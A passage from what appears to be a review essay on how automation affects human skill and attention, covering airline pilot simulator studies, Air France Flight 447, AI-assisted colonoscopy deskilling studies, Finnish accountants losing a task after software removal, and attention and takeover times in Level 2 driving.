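| Failure | Remarked on it | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
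| Skewed heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| False airspeed | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall |

Almost everyone noticed that something was wrong, which is the first step in taking over, but pilots did worse at the later steps. All five pilots who did not compare altimeters followed the faulty one away from their altitude. When the airspeed reading was false, most pilots diagnosed the problem only after the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column when a stall is near, had gone off. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose but only five added power. Half the pilots set off the stick shaker between four and 13 times. Pilots who said their airline's training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others, perhaps because the training covered only a few familiar failures.

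### Wandering thoughts

Airlines expect pilots to follow along while the computer navigates, for example by checking each new course against a chart, which ought to exercise the same skills as navigating themselves. To find out whether pilots were following along, an experimenter asked them roughly every two minutes whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally or something unrelated. Unrelated thoughts took up 20% of the time with full automation, 11.7% when pilots flew by hand with the flight director and 6.9% when they flew on raw data. They also took up 20% of the time with the flight management computer and 5% without it. Designers meant cockpit automation to free pilots to think ahead, as Werfelman (2015) notes in *Use It or Lose It*, but in uneventful periods the pilots' minds sometimes wandered instead.

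Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stick shaker more often (0.76). These thoughts were not correlated with performance on hand-eye skills. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the flight under automation lose the ability to do the mental work of flying.

The correlations are consistent with that but do not establish it. With only 16 pilots, the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The researchers also measured wandering thoughts and errors in the same simulator sessions, so a pilot who was tired or bored that day might have had more of both without having lost any skill. If so, the problem would be attention, and more practice at navigating by radio beacon would not fix it.

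### Why procedures fade before steering does

Casner and colleagues expected this pattern because of an experiment that Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer published in 1971, in which people trained to fly on instruments until they were proficient, stopped flying altogether and were tested again four months later. Their well-learned hand-eye skills had held up surprisingly well, but their ability to recall procedures, keep track of which steps remained, picture the aircraft's position and do mental calculations had deteriorated significantly. *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) reports that Prophet's 1976 review of pilots' skill retention also found that motor skills last longer, with much of them left after six months. American rules reflect the difference by letting pilots go much longer without practice if they fly by sight than if they fly on instruments.

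The amount of early practice explains part of this. Pilots repeat the scan and the control movements until they no longer have to think about them, but few practise a particular navigation procedure that often. The kind of task probably matters too. When an aircraft drifts off its path, a moving needle shows the pilot that a correction is needed, but nothing moves when a pilot forgets a step. The four pilots who read out an altitude and then did not descend had the right information, but the old instruments had no map or computer to remind them to use it.

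The rule has exceptions. One of the works that Casner and colleagues cite in support, a 2011 study of anaesthesia training, found, according to its title, that complex procedural skills lasted at least a year after a single simulator session. How well people learn a procedure, and how closely the test resembles the training, may matter as much as whether the skill is mental or manual.

Airline pilots also differ from Mengelkoch's participants in that they never stop flying, so his rates of forgetting do not apply to them. Leonidov tries to calculate how often pilots need practice using a formula for exponential forgetting, R(t) = R(0)e^(−λt), in which R is the skill left after time t and λ is the rate of loss. Leonidov uses a 30% decline in cognitive skills over four months as an input and attributes it to Casner and colleagues, but they measured no such decline. Four months was the break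 in the 1971 experiment, and the only similar figure in the Casner paper is the 30% of the variation in navigation errors that wandering thoughts accounted for. The mistake matters because a 30% loss in four months would, by this formula, bring a pilot down to Leonidov's minimum of 80% after only two and a half months.

### Recent practice against total experience

*Flying the Needles* (2016), by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann, is less reassuring about hand-eye skills. An airline's rostering department randomly selected 126 of its pilots to fly an approach to Munich by hand, on raw data, in a full-motion simulator. The wind was gusty, and the runway came into view only at 270 feet. The pilots fell into four groups, based on rank and whether they flew the short-haul Airbus A320 or the long-haul A340.

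| Group | Pilots | Average total hours | Landings in past 30 days | Years since flight school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 3,438 | 16.1 | 5.8 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 11,276 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 7,204 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 14,969 | 3.5 | 24.4 |

Fleet was the strongest predictor of accuracy, and long-haul pilots did worse. In *Stirring the Pot*, Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018) reanalysed the same flights and gave figures for each fleet in dots, the marks on the cockpit display that show how far the aircraft is from the ideal path. Between 1,000 and 270 feet, where pilots have to hold a stable approach in cloud, the average deviation works out at 0.15 dots for short-haul pilots and 0.29 for long-haul. Closer to the ground, it was 0.42 for short-haul pilots and 0.65 for long-haul.

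Comparing the four groups roughly separates the effect of recent practice from that of experience. The short-haul first officers had the fewest total hours but were not the worst group. The short-haul captains did no worse than the long-haul first officers, although the captains were older and had left flight school earlier. Rank and age had only minor effects. Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded that recent practice predicts accuracy better than total hours, hours on the aircraft type or time since flight school. An earlier analysis by Ebbatson also found that flying in the preceding weeks mattered more than total career hours.

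Long-haul pilots, who were less practised, also made more control inputs than short-haul pilots, with worse results. Flight instructors recommend moving the sidestick of these Airbus models along one axis at a time, but long-haul pilots more often moved it along both at once, which the researchers call "stirring the pot". Pilots who mostly used one axis tended to stay closer to the path, though few of the differences were statistically reliable. Extra control inputs add to workload, so a pilot who is out of practice may have less attention left for navigation and diagnosing problems.

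The average long-haul pilot was still well inside the licensing limit of one dot, but some pilots exceeded it. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, compared long-haul captains with short-haul first officers. Its sample probably included many of the same pilots. Seven of 27 captains and two of 30 first officers exceeded the limit at some point in the approach and would have failed a licensing check.

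### How the two studies fit together

Casner and colleagues describe manual control as largely intact, while Haslbeck and Hoermann describe it as eroding. Most of this disagreement comes from how they measured it. Casner and colleagues counted a course-following error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, so they would not have detected the difference between average deviations of 0.15 and 0.29 dots. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured every small departure from the path, so they could detect a loss of precision long before it became dangerous. Serious failures were about equally common. Two of the 16 pilots in the 747 study lost the glide slope on raw data, and eight of the 57 in the smaller Airbus study deviated from it by more than the one-dot limit.

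The samples also differ. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues chose pilots at random because they expected skilled pilots to be more willing to volunteer, whereas the 747 pilots were volunteers. The 747-400 is also a long-haul aircraft, so its pilots probably resembled the less practised groups at the European airline, but the 747 study had no short-haul group for comparison. Casner and colleagues found no effect of recent practice on hand-eye skills, but only two of their pilots ever practised on raw data, so they had little chance of finding one.

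The Airbus studies did not test how well pilots navigate or diagnose failures, so they do not contradict the finding that these are the weaker skills. Together, the results suggest that pilots who rarely fly by hand become less precise but usually stay within safe limits, and that they can lose track of the flight altogether when they have to do the mental work themselves.

It is harder to say whether automation causes this, because all of these simulator studies tested each pilot at one point in a career and none measured how well the same person had flown before. A pilot who navigated poorly in 2014 may already have done so in flight school. The Airbus studies are also harder to interpret because the A340 is over four times heavier than the A320 and lands faster. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but Haslbeck and colleagues accept that pilots may not be able to fly them identically.

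Even if lack of practice explains the whole gap between the fleets, the long-haul pilots may lack practice because of their schedules rather than automation. They make few landings because each flight takes many hours, and they would make few even without an autopilot. The short-haul pilots also flew highly automated aircraft, and they kept their accuracy. The comparison shows what happens to pilots who fly fewer approaches, although *Flying the Needles* attributes the erosion of fine-motor skills to flight deck automation in its subtitle. To isolate the effect of automation, researchers would have to follow the same pilots for years, or randomly assign some of them to fly by hand more often.

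A simulator test is also a poor guide to how pilots react to a real emergency, because they know they are being tested and expect something to go wrong.

### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Papers on pilots' skills, including those by Haslbeck and his co-authors, often cite the accident as an example of inadequate manual flying. The official account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigators.

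The captain had left to rest, and two co-pilots were in charge at 35,000 feet. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and at 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrust. The speed displayed on the left side fell from about 275 knots to 60 and stayed wrong for 29 seconds. The co-pilot at the controls made large sideways inputs and pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, losing speed. At 2:10:51 the stall warning started, and it lasted 54 seconds. He applied full power and kept pulling back. By the time the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft had stalled and was falling at 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the sea at 2:14:28.

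Some of the record fits the idea that the pilots had lost skill, since their hours under automation gave them little practice flying by hand. The co-pilot at the controls had flown 61 hours in the previous 30 days but made only one landing. The other two pilots had made two and three landings, much like the long-haul groups in the Airbus study.

But they had hardly had a chance to learn the skill they most needed. The BEA refers to "the non-existence of manual flying at high altitude", where the margin between normal flight and a stall is small. The co-pilots had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions at about 10,000 feet, where they expected the warning and had prepared their response. This is impaired skill formation rather than deskilling. Choosing a lower autonomy level on ordinary flights would not have helped much, since EASA advises pilots to practise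 manual flying away from the altitudes at which airliners normally cruise.

Both co-pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the six months before the accident, the one at the controls only four months before it. Neither connected the exercise with what they were seeing. In the simulator, they had known which failure was coming, and it could appear as a simple disagreement between instruments. Over the Atlantic, it came with the loss of the autopilot, turbulence and a stream of messages. As in the 747 study, practising a failure in a familiar form did not ensure that pilots would recognise it in another.

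Surprise made the co-pilots' task harder. The BEA describes their cooperation breaking down within about a minute. One read out messages in a disorganised way and repeatedly called for the captain, while the other struggled to keep the wings level. Neither explained clearly what he was trying to do. Recent practice might have left them with more attention to spare, but the investigators could not measure that.

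The displays were also misleading. The flight director's bars disappeared and later reappeared, directing the pilot to raise the nose. The BEA thinks he probably followed them, which would help explain why he disregarded the stall warning. That warning also stopped when the speed readings became invalid, although the aircraft was still stalled. When he finally pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the correct action seemed to make things worse.

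The captain had by far the most experience, with 10,988 flying hours, but he had not seen how the emergency began. When he came back, his colleagues could tell him only that they had lost control and had tried everything. His skill at handling the aircraft was of little use because he had not been following what happened.

In the 747 simulator, 15 of 16 pilots with false airspeed also came close to a stall, but 14 lowered the nose at the first warning. As far as the paper describes, they had no misleading flight director bars to make them doubt the warning. They also knew they were taking part in an experiment. The comparison suggests that most pilots retain the basic response to a stall after years of flying with automation, but that surprise and misleading displays can still prevent them from using it.

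Accident statistics seldom make these distinctions. Leonidov counted 73 cases between 2010 and 2024 in which airliners went out of control in flight, and assigned a "manual skill factor" to 41 of them. The label covers poor manual flying, late recognition of the aircraft's state and improper control inputs. But late recognition is not a failure of manual skill, and an improper input can result from a wrong diagnosis, as the nose-up inputs on Flight 447 probably did.

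## What happened to doctors and accountants when the tool was taken away

The studies of airline pilots took place in simulators, and none had measured the same pilots earlier. Records from real workplaces can partly make up for these limits if a tool arrives or disappears on a known date. In Poland, after clinics started using AI, experienced doctors working without it found fewer precancerous growths than they had before. In Finland, accountants struggled with a standard part of their job after their employer removed the software that had done it for years. The accountants' case is better evidence of lost skill, although it involves only a handful of people.

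### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 as part of a trial. The system switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the doctors did not choose when to use it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the system was introduced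 with those done without AI in the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction.

The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards on days without AI. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed it. A comment in the same journal called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling (quoted in Healthcare in Europe, 2025).

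The results on days with AI make it harder to attribute the decline to a loss of unaided skill. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 examinations (25.3%), below the 28.4% they had achieved alone before. If they had only become worse at searching unaided, the AI should have made up for much of the loss. In an earlier randomized trial, the same device raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken these doctors to about 34%. They fell about nine percentage points short of that rate with AI, but only six points short of their earlier rate without it. A cause that lowers both rates, such as patients with fewer adenomas, fits this pattern better.

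Budzyń and colleagues instead suspect that trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in them also use AI, and therefore search less well when it is off. If AI adds very little, the rate with AI should have stayed near 28.4%, and chance could explain why it was 25.3%. So the AI-assisted rate is evidence against deskilling only if the device works about as well as the earlier trial suggested.

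### What else changed

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. The new patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the researchers could not adjust for, especially since the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of them. The doctors were not necessarily busier, because they no longer had screening patients, but the researchers could not check whether they were hurrying because they had no data on how long each inspection took.

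The study did not compare its results with those of centres that had no AI during the same months, so the review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation, longer-term trends and a change in the mix of patients among the other possible explanations.

The decline was also uneven. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall figure would have been about 26%. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

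The doctors also did not find fewer of the most dangerous growths. Advanced adenomas per examination stayed at about 0.06, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a difference, but they suggest that any extra missed adenomas were mostly less advanced.

Even if AI did cause the decline, a change in attention or habit seems a more plausible explanation than deskilling. The doctors had decades of practice and still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, so they are unlikely to have forgotten within three months how to find adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around less during a colonoscopy when AI was on.

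In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors reallocate their skills, practising less the part of a task that a tool does reliably and paying more attention to the rest, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. On this view, the change is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Doctors may have shifted their attention in this way, but the Polish study did not measure it. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that doctors wait for the AI's marks instead of searching systematically.

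Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied to the letters by describing their work as hypothesis-generating and calling for trials to find out "whether this effect is genuine". Their reply was much more cautious than the comment the journal had published with the study.

### Two studies that found no decline

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at a single centre from January 2021 to December 2023. Half of the examination rooms had AI. The researchers matched patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it, leaving 4,712 for analysis. They used a running tally of results to track how detection changed over time. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before AI arrived continued to improve even when working without it, while those who had started below 25% neither improved nor declined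 without it.

Three years is much longer than three months, but it also gives doctors time to improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the results reassuring, but notes that the study covered one centre, included no beginners, and had developers of the AI system among its authors.

The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) points out that doctors found significantly more large adenomas, and more than twice as many invasive cancers, without AI than with it. It suggests that AI distracts doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. Alternatively, the matching may have failed to make the two groups of patients equally healthy. If sicker patients ended up in the rooms without AI, detection there would look better than it was, which would also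 weaken the evidence against deskilling.

The Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, is the closest to a test of withdrawal. (Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.) Thirteen doctors at three clinics first worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and did 5,013 colonoscopies in total. Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and six had done more. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or larger. (Polyps are growths on the bowel wall, and adenomas are one kind.)

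| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, their rate of finding polyps was about the same as at the start, once the researchers allowed for which doctor did each examination. The unadjusted rate was higher in the last phase, when doctors with high rates did more of the examinations. The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly in any phase. Their odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times their odds before it was introduced, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.70, with a range of 0.55 to 0.90. A loss as large as the Polish estimate looks unlikely among the experienced Norwegian doctors, but a smaller one remains possible.

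The two studies measured slightly different things, however. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI entirely by the last phase, whereas the Polish doctors still had it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI, which would fit a change in attention better than a loss of skill. But Okumura and colleagues studied a centre that also used AI in only some examinations, and detection without AI did not decline there.

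Polyp size may also matter. If the Polish doctors mainly missed small adenomas, a Norwegian count that starts at 5 millimetres might not show the same problem.

It is still unclear whether doctors who learn with AI become equally good without it. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, but the study compared only six doctors. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which combines five randomized trials, calls unaided performance after such training the priority question for future research.

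### The accountants

Fixed-asset accounting involves recording how much value things like buildings, machines and vehicles lose each year. In Finland, the loss of value in a company's accounts can differ from the one on its tax return, and an accountant must track the difference. Otherwise, it grows over the years and becomes hard to trace. The work is tedious and the rules change often, but a director of the national association of accounting firms said that in principle every accountant should be able to do it.

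*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) is a study of a firm with nearly 1,000 employees that used specialised accounting software from 2008 to 2015. (Their earlier paper on the case, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), says the firm used it for over a decade.) The accountants entered each asset's price and a depreciation method. The software did the calculations, produced a report that looked exactly like the tax office's form, and supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. The vendor updated it whenever the law changed.

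The accountants were still legally responsible for the reports, but they gradually stopped doing things that would have maintained their ability to check them. "Surely you give up thinking about things for yourself," one of them told the researchers. They rarely used a help function that explained the software's calculations. One accountant often stopped listening in training sessions about new rules, because the software would apply the rules anyway. Another copied the software's explanations straight into her replies to the tax office.

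The loss stayed hidden because the reports were correct whether or not the accountants understood them. Questions from the tax office had often drawn attention to errors and unclear entries, but they almost stopped once the firm had the software. Nobody had to do the work by hand, so nobody found out that the accountants no longer could. The firm made one accountant responsible for attending outside courses and teaching the others, but did not require the others to attend and never tested what they knew. Managers saw that the work took less time and had no obvious reason to use some of the time saved for practice.

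Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe this as a loop. People rely on the software because the task is burdensome, and the software's good results make them complacent. They then pay less attention and lose skill, so doing the task themselves would be even more burdensome, and they rely on the software more. In a similar loop, managers stop enforcing training when performance looks good. As long as the software works, neither loop produces a failure that would alert anyone.

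In 2015, managers replaced the software with a general accounting system because they wanted the whole firm to use one platform. The accountants asked for certain features, but they could not list everything they needed because they did not know everything the old software had done. The new system lacked a supposed "luxury feature", which turned out to allocate the differences between the accounts and the tax returns. The accountant responsible for training the others left soon after the change.

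For a year or more, nobody made these allocations. The firm learned of the problem when the tax office and clients asked why the balance sheets did not match, and it had to bring in the old vendor's consultants to reconstruct the figures. The accountants failed at the first step of a takeover because they did not know there was anything to do, whereas almost all the pilots in the 747 simulator noticed the faulty instruments.

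This evidence has different weaknesses from the colonoscopy data. The researchers interviewed 16 people, only four of whom had experienced the loss themselves, and relied on their memories instead of testing their skills. At least one of the four had never done this kind of accounting before the software arrived, so it had hindered her from learning the skill in the first place. The rules had also changed in the meantime, so even an accountant who remembered everything from 2008 would have had to catch up. A badly planned change of systems also caused some of the trouble.

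A real loss of skill is still more plausible among the accountants than among the doctors in the Polish study, because the accountants had left the task to software for seven years, while the doctors had used AI for three months and kept practising without it. One accountant had long experience of the work before 2008, and she too felt unsure how to do it when the software was gone.

The accountants slowly recovered much of the skill they had lost. They studied the tax rules, worked backwards from the old software's spreadsheets to see how it had calculated its figures, and wrote manuals for one another. The firm held workshops and made outside training compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the software's removal, their skills were clearly improving.

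## How attention and takeover suffer in Level 2 driving

A driver whose car makes a mistake may have two seconds to respond, while the Finnish accountants had about two years to relearn their work. At Level 2, the car steers and controls speed, and the driver has to watch the road the whole time but has almost nothing else to do while the system works. The vigilance experiments Bainbridge cited suggest that people cannot keep this up for long. Most research on Level 2 drivers measures where they look, where they keep their hands and how quickly they respond, and few studies test whether they can still drive as well as before.

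Drivers decide for themselves when to switch these systems on and off. *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?* reports that 76% of surveyed users said they switch the system off when they do not trust it, but only 26% said they do so when they are bored and 22% when they notice they are getting sleepy. So people lower the autonomy level much more often because they doubt the car than because they doubt their own alertness.

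### A month with Volvo's Pilot Assist

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, and MIT's AgeLab lent cars to volunteers in Massachusetts for four weeks and filmed them driving. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reported the first results, from 20 drivers. After a month with Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as they were at the start. They were also over 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually, although Pilot Assist required them to hold it.

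Those figures are out of date because the researchers later found errors in how they had coded the Volvo footage. After they recoded all of it, the figures rose, with drivers more than three times as likely to show disengagement and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. Only ten of the 20 volunteers had Pilot Assist.

IIHS's correction describes both numbers as comparisons with the start of the study. But *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), which analysed an updated version of the same ten drivers' data, gives 17.4 as the comparison with manual driving in the last two weeks and 9.55 as the comparison with the first two weeks of Pilot Assist. Both are ratios of odds, and the 17.4 could plausibly be anywhere from 3.4 to 88. The drivers had both hands off the wheel for 0.5% of their time with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks and 6.2% in the last two.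 The group used Pilot Assist for only about an hour of the analysed driving in those last two weeks, so the 17.4 figure is based on less than four minutes of hands-off driving.

Reagan and colleagues added two more groups, for a total of 29 drivers. The table gives the percentage of highway driving time that drivers spent handling a phone, the car's controls, food or other objects.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
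|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1 | 16.8 | 5.7 | 18.8 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8 | 9.6 | 7.4 | 24.7 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2 | 18.7 | 31.8 | 33.7 |

At first, groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, perhaps because they did not trust it yet. Two weeks later, they were more distracted with it than without it, although the increase in group A could be due to chance. Group C was distracted for about a third of its time with Pilot Assist from the beginning. Drivers in group B almost never took both hands off the wheel, while those in group C did so about 2% of the time.

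It is hard to say why group C differed, because its members also did more highway driving, had a newer version of the software, and received training that emphasised the system's benefits, while the other groups' training emphasised its limits. Since all the volunteers chose when to use Pilot Assist, some may have switched it on because they wanted to eat or pick up a phone. The automation would not have caused their wish to do something else, but they would still have been looking away from the road while nobody else was watching it.

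Having to steer seems to reduce distraction. In the final two weeks, drivers in all three groups were less distracted when using adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance but leaves the steering to the driver, than when using Pilot Assist.

### Learning to satisfy the reminders

Most Level 2 systems remind drivers to pay attention. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied how 14 people who had never used partial automation responded to these reminders during a month with a Tesla Model 3. Tesla's Autopilot used a sensor that registers turning force on the wheel to infer whether the driver was holding it. If the sensor registered none, the car showed a silent message and a flashing blue light. After up to 15 seconds it sounded tones, and if the driver still did not respond, it slowed down and locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of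 the trip.

The drivers set off 3,858 alerts in 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, and 98% of these ended at the silent stage. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of silent alerts rose by 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of escalated alerts fell by 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5. The drivers were learning how long they could wait before responding. The share of time they drove with no hands on the wheel around the silent alerts also rose by 33 percentage points over the same period. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, said that people will behave this way if they learn from a system that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

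A nudge of this kind is much like approving an agent's action without reading it. The driver responds to the prompt on time, but the response doesn't show whether they looked at the road.

The reminders made long lapses rarer. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, though one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 in total. Nobody knows whether many short lapses are safer than a few long ones. The study also had no comparison group without reminders, so it cannot show how inattentive these drivers would otherwise have become.

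### How long a takeover takes

In a car, the steps of a takeover overlap. The driver looks back at the road and takes hold of the wheel, but can be holding the wheel before understanding the situation.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the interval between a warning or hazard and the driver's first intervention. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Level 2 conditions averaged 2.14 seconds, and conditions with higher levels of automation averaged 2.80 seconds. A car at 65 miles per hour travels about 62 metres in 2.14 seconds.

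| Difference between conditions | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | +1.19 s |
| Looking at something else, hands free | +0.29 s |
| A warning, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual warning alone (few studies) | −1.41 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
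| A long time available, compared with a short one | +1.35 s |

The last row shows that takeover time is partly a choice, because drivers who have more time use it. The 19.79-second average came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown. A single earlier takeover has a large enough effect to suggest that drivers who have not had to take over for months would be slower than these averages.

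The measured takeover time also ends before the takeover does. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) measure up to the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake by more than 10%. They prefer this to the moment when the hands return to the wheel, because that moment hardly varies between situations and seems to be mostly reflex. But a short takeover time does not mean the driver took over well, since a driver can respond within two seconds by swerving into the next lane. Drivers under severe time pressure tend to respond quickly and badly, and getting the car back under stable control takes longer than either measure suggests.

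Average takeover times also understate how long the slowest drivers need. In one experiment listed by Liang and colleagues, younger drivers who had been reading took an average of 3.61 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.79. Takeover times typically have a long tail of slow responses. If these followed a log-normal curve, a common shape for such data, one driver in 20 would need about seven seconds or more. A system designed around the average would give those drivers roughly half the time they need. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that cars which hand back control should predict how long a particular driver will take and add a buffer. The buffer should not be too long, since drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm.

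Nearly all of these times come from simulators, and only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Simulator times may not carry over to the road, since Liang and colleagues calculate an average of just 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers recorded.

Manual drivers also need time to react, so takeover times must be compared with manual reaction times to show whether automation slows people down. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes experiments that made this comparison. When a sudden crosswind pushed the car out of its lane, drivers using partial automation took 1.27 seconds to steer, compared with 0.69 seconds for manual drivers. When the system failed to react to a braking car ahead, drivers braked 1.0 to 1.5 seconds later than in manual driving. However, drivers who knew the system's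 limits and had experience with it could brake about as quickly as manual drivers.

### Why hands on the wheel are not enough

A hand on the wheel saves the time it takes to reach for it, but the driver still has to notice and understand the problem. In the Tesla study, drivers already had at least one hand on the wheel before about half of the silent alerts and in eight of the nine lockouts in which the video showed their hands. They were touching the wheel without turning it, so the sensor did not register them, and they then missed or ignored up to half a minute of warnings. Other drivers stopped alerts by moving the wheel with a knee, so the sensor could also accept a driver who was looking at a phone.

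Regulators have responded by requiring new systems to monitor where drivers look. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider et al., 2026) reports that around 28% of cars newly registered worldwide in 2024 had partial automation. Older systems, approved under United Nations Regulation 79, typically check for hands on the wheel. New approvals fall under Regulation 171, which requires the car to track the driver's gaze, or head position as a fallback, and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel while they are looking at the road. Both kinds are in use as of 2026. Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, scores driver monitoring as a whole, with no separate score for detecting hands. Nkusi and colleagues therefore expect more hands-free systems, including in cities.

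A simulator study tested a new type of hands-free system. It warned drivers who looked away for more than five seconds at a stretch, as Regulation 171 requires, or for a total of ten seconds within any 30, as in the Euro NCAP protocol. A driver could therefore look away for almost a third of the time without a warning. A driver who triggered the warning with a single long look away could cancel it by looking back at the road for a fifth of a second.

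In the first of two studies, 22 people drove the same 25-minute city route five times. They had a tablet with videos and a quiz. The researchers asked them to make the journey comfortable but reminded them before every drive that they had to monitor the car. The system made no mistakes until late in the fifth drive, when it drove towards a construction barrier without braking or warning the driver. A speed limit sign of 10 kilometres per hour stood 50 metres before the barrier. At 30 kilometres per hour, the driver had just under six seconds between the sign and the barrier.

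Nineteen of the 22 intervened only after passing the sign. Eight came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and two hit the barrier. Some of the others may have seen the barrier early and waited to see whether the car would brake, as it always had. That would also be a failure of supervision, but gaze monitoring could not detect it because the driver would be looking at the barrier.

In the second study, the system told the 23 drivers to take over five times in every drive, for example at difficult junctions. Nkusi and colleagues conclude that these requests kept drivers more attentive and improved their response to the final failure. Part of the difference may have existed from the start, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies and the second group trusted the system less before its first drive. Still, the result fits Bainbridge's point that people stay in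 practice when they often have to step in for a machine. Neither study included a system that required hands on the wheel, so they cannot show whether holding it would have helped.

### Letting the driver steer a little

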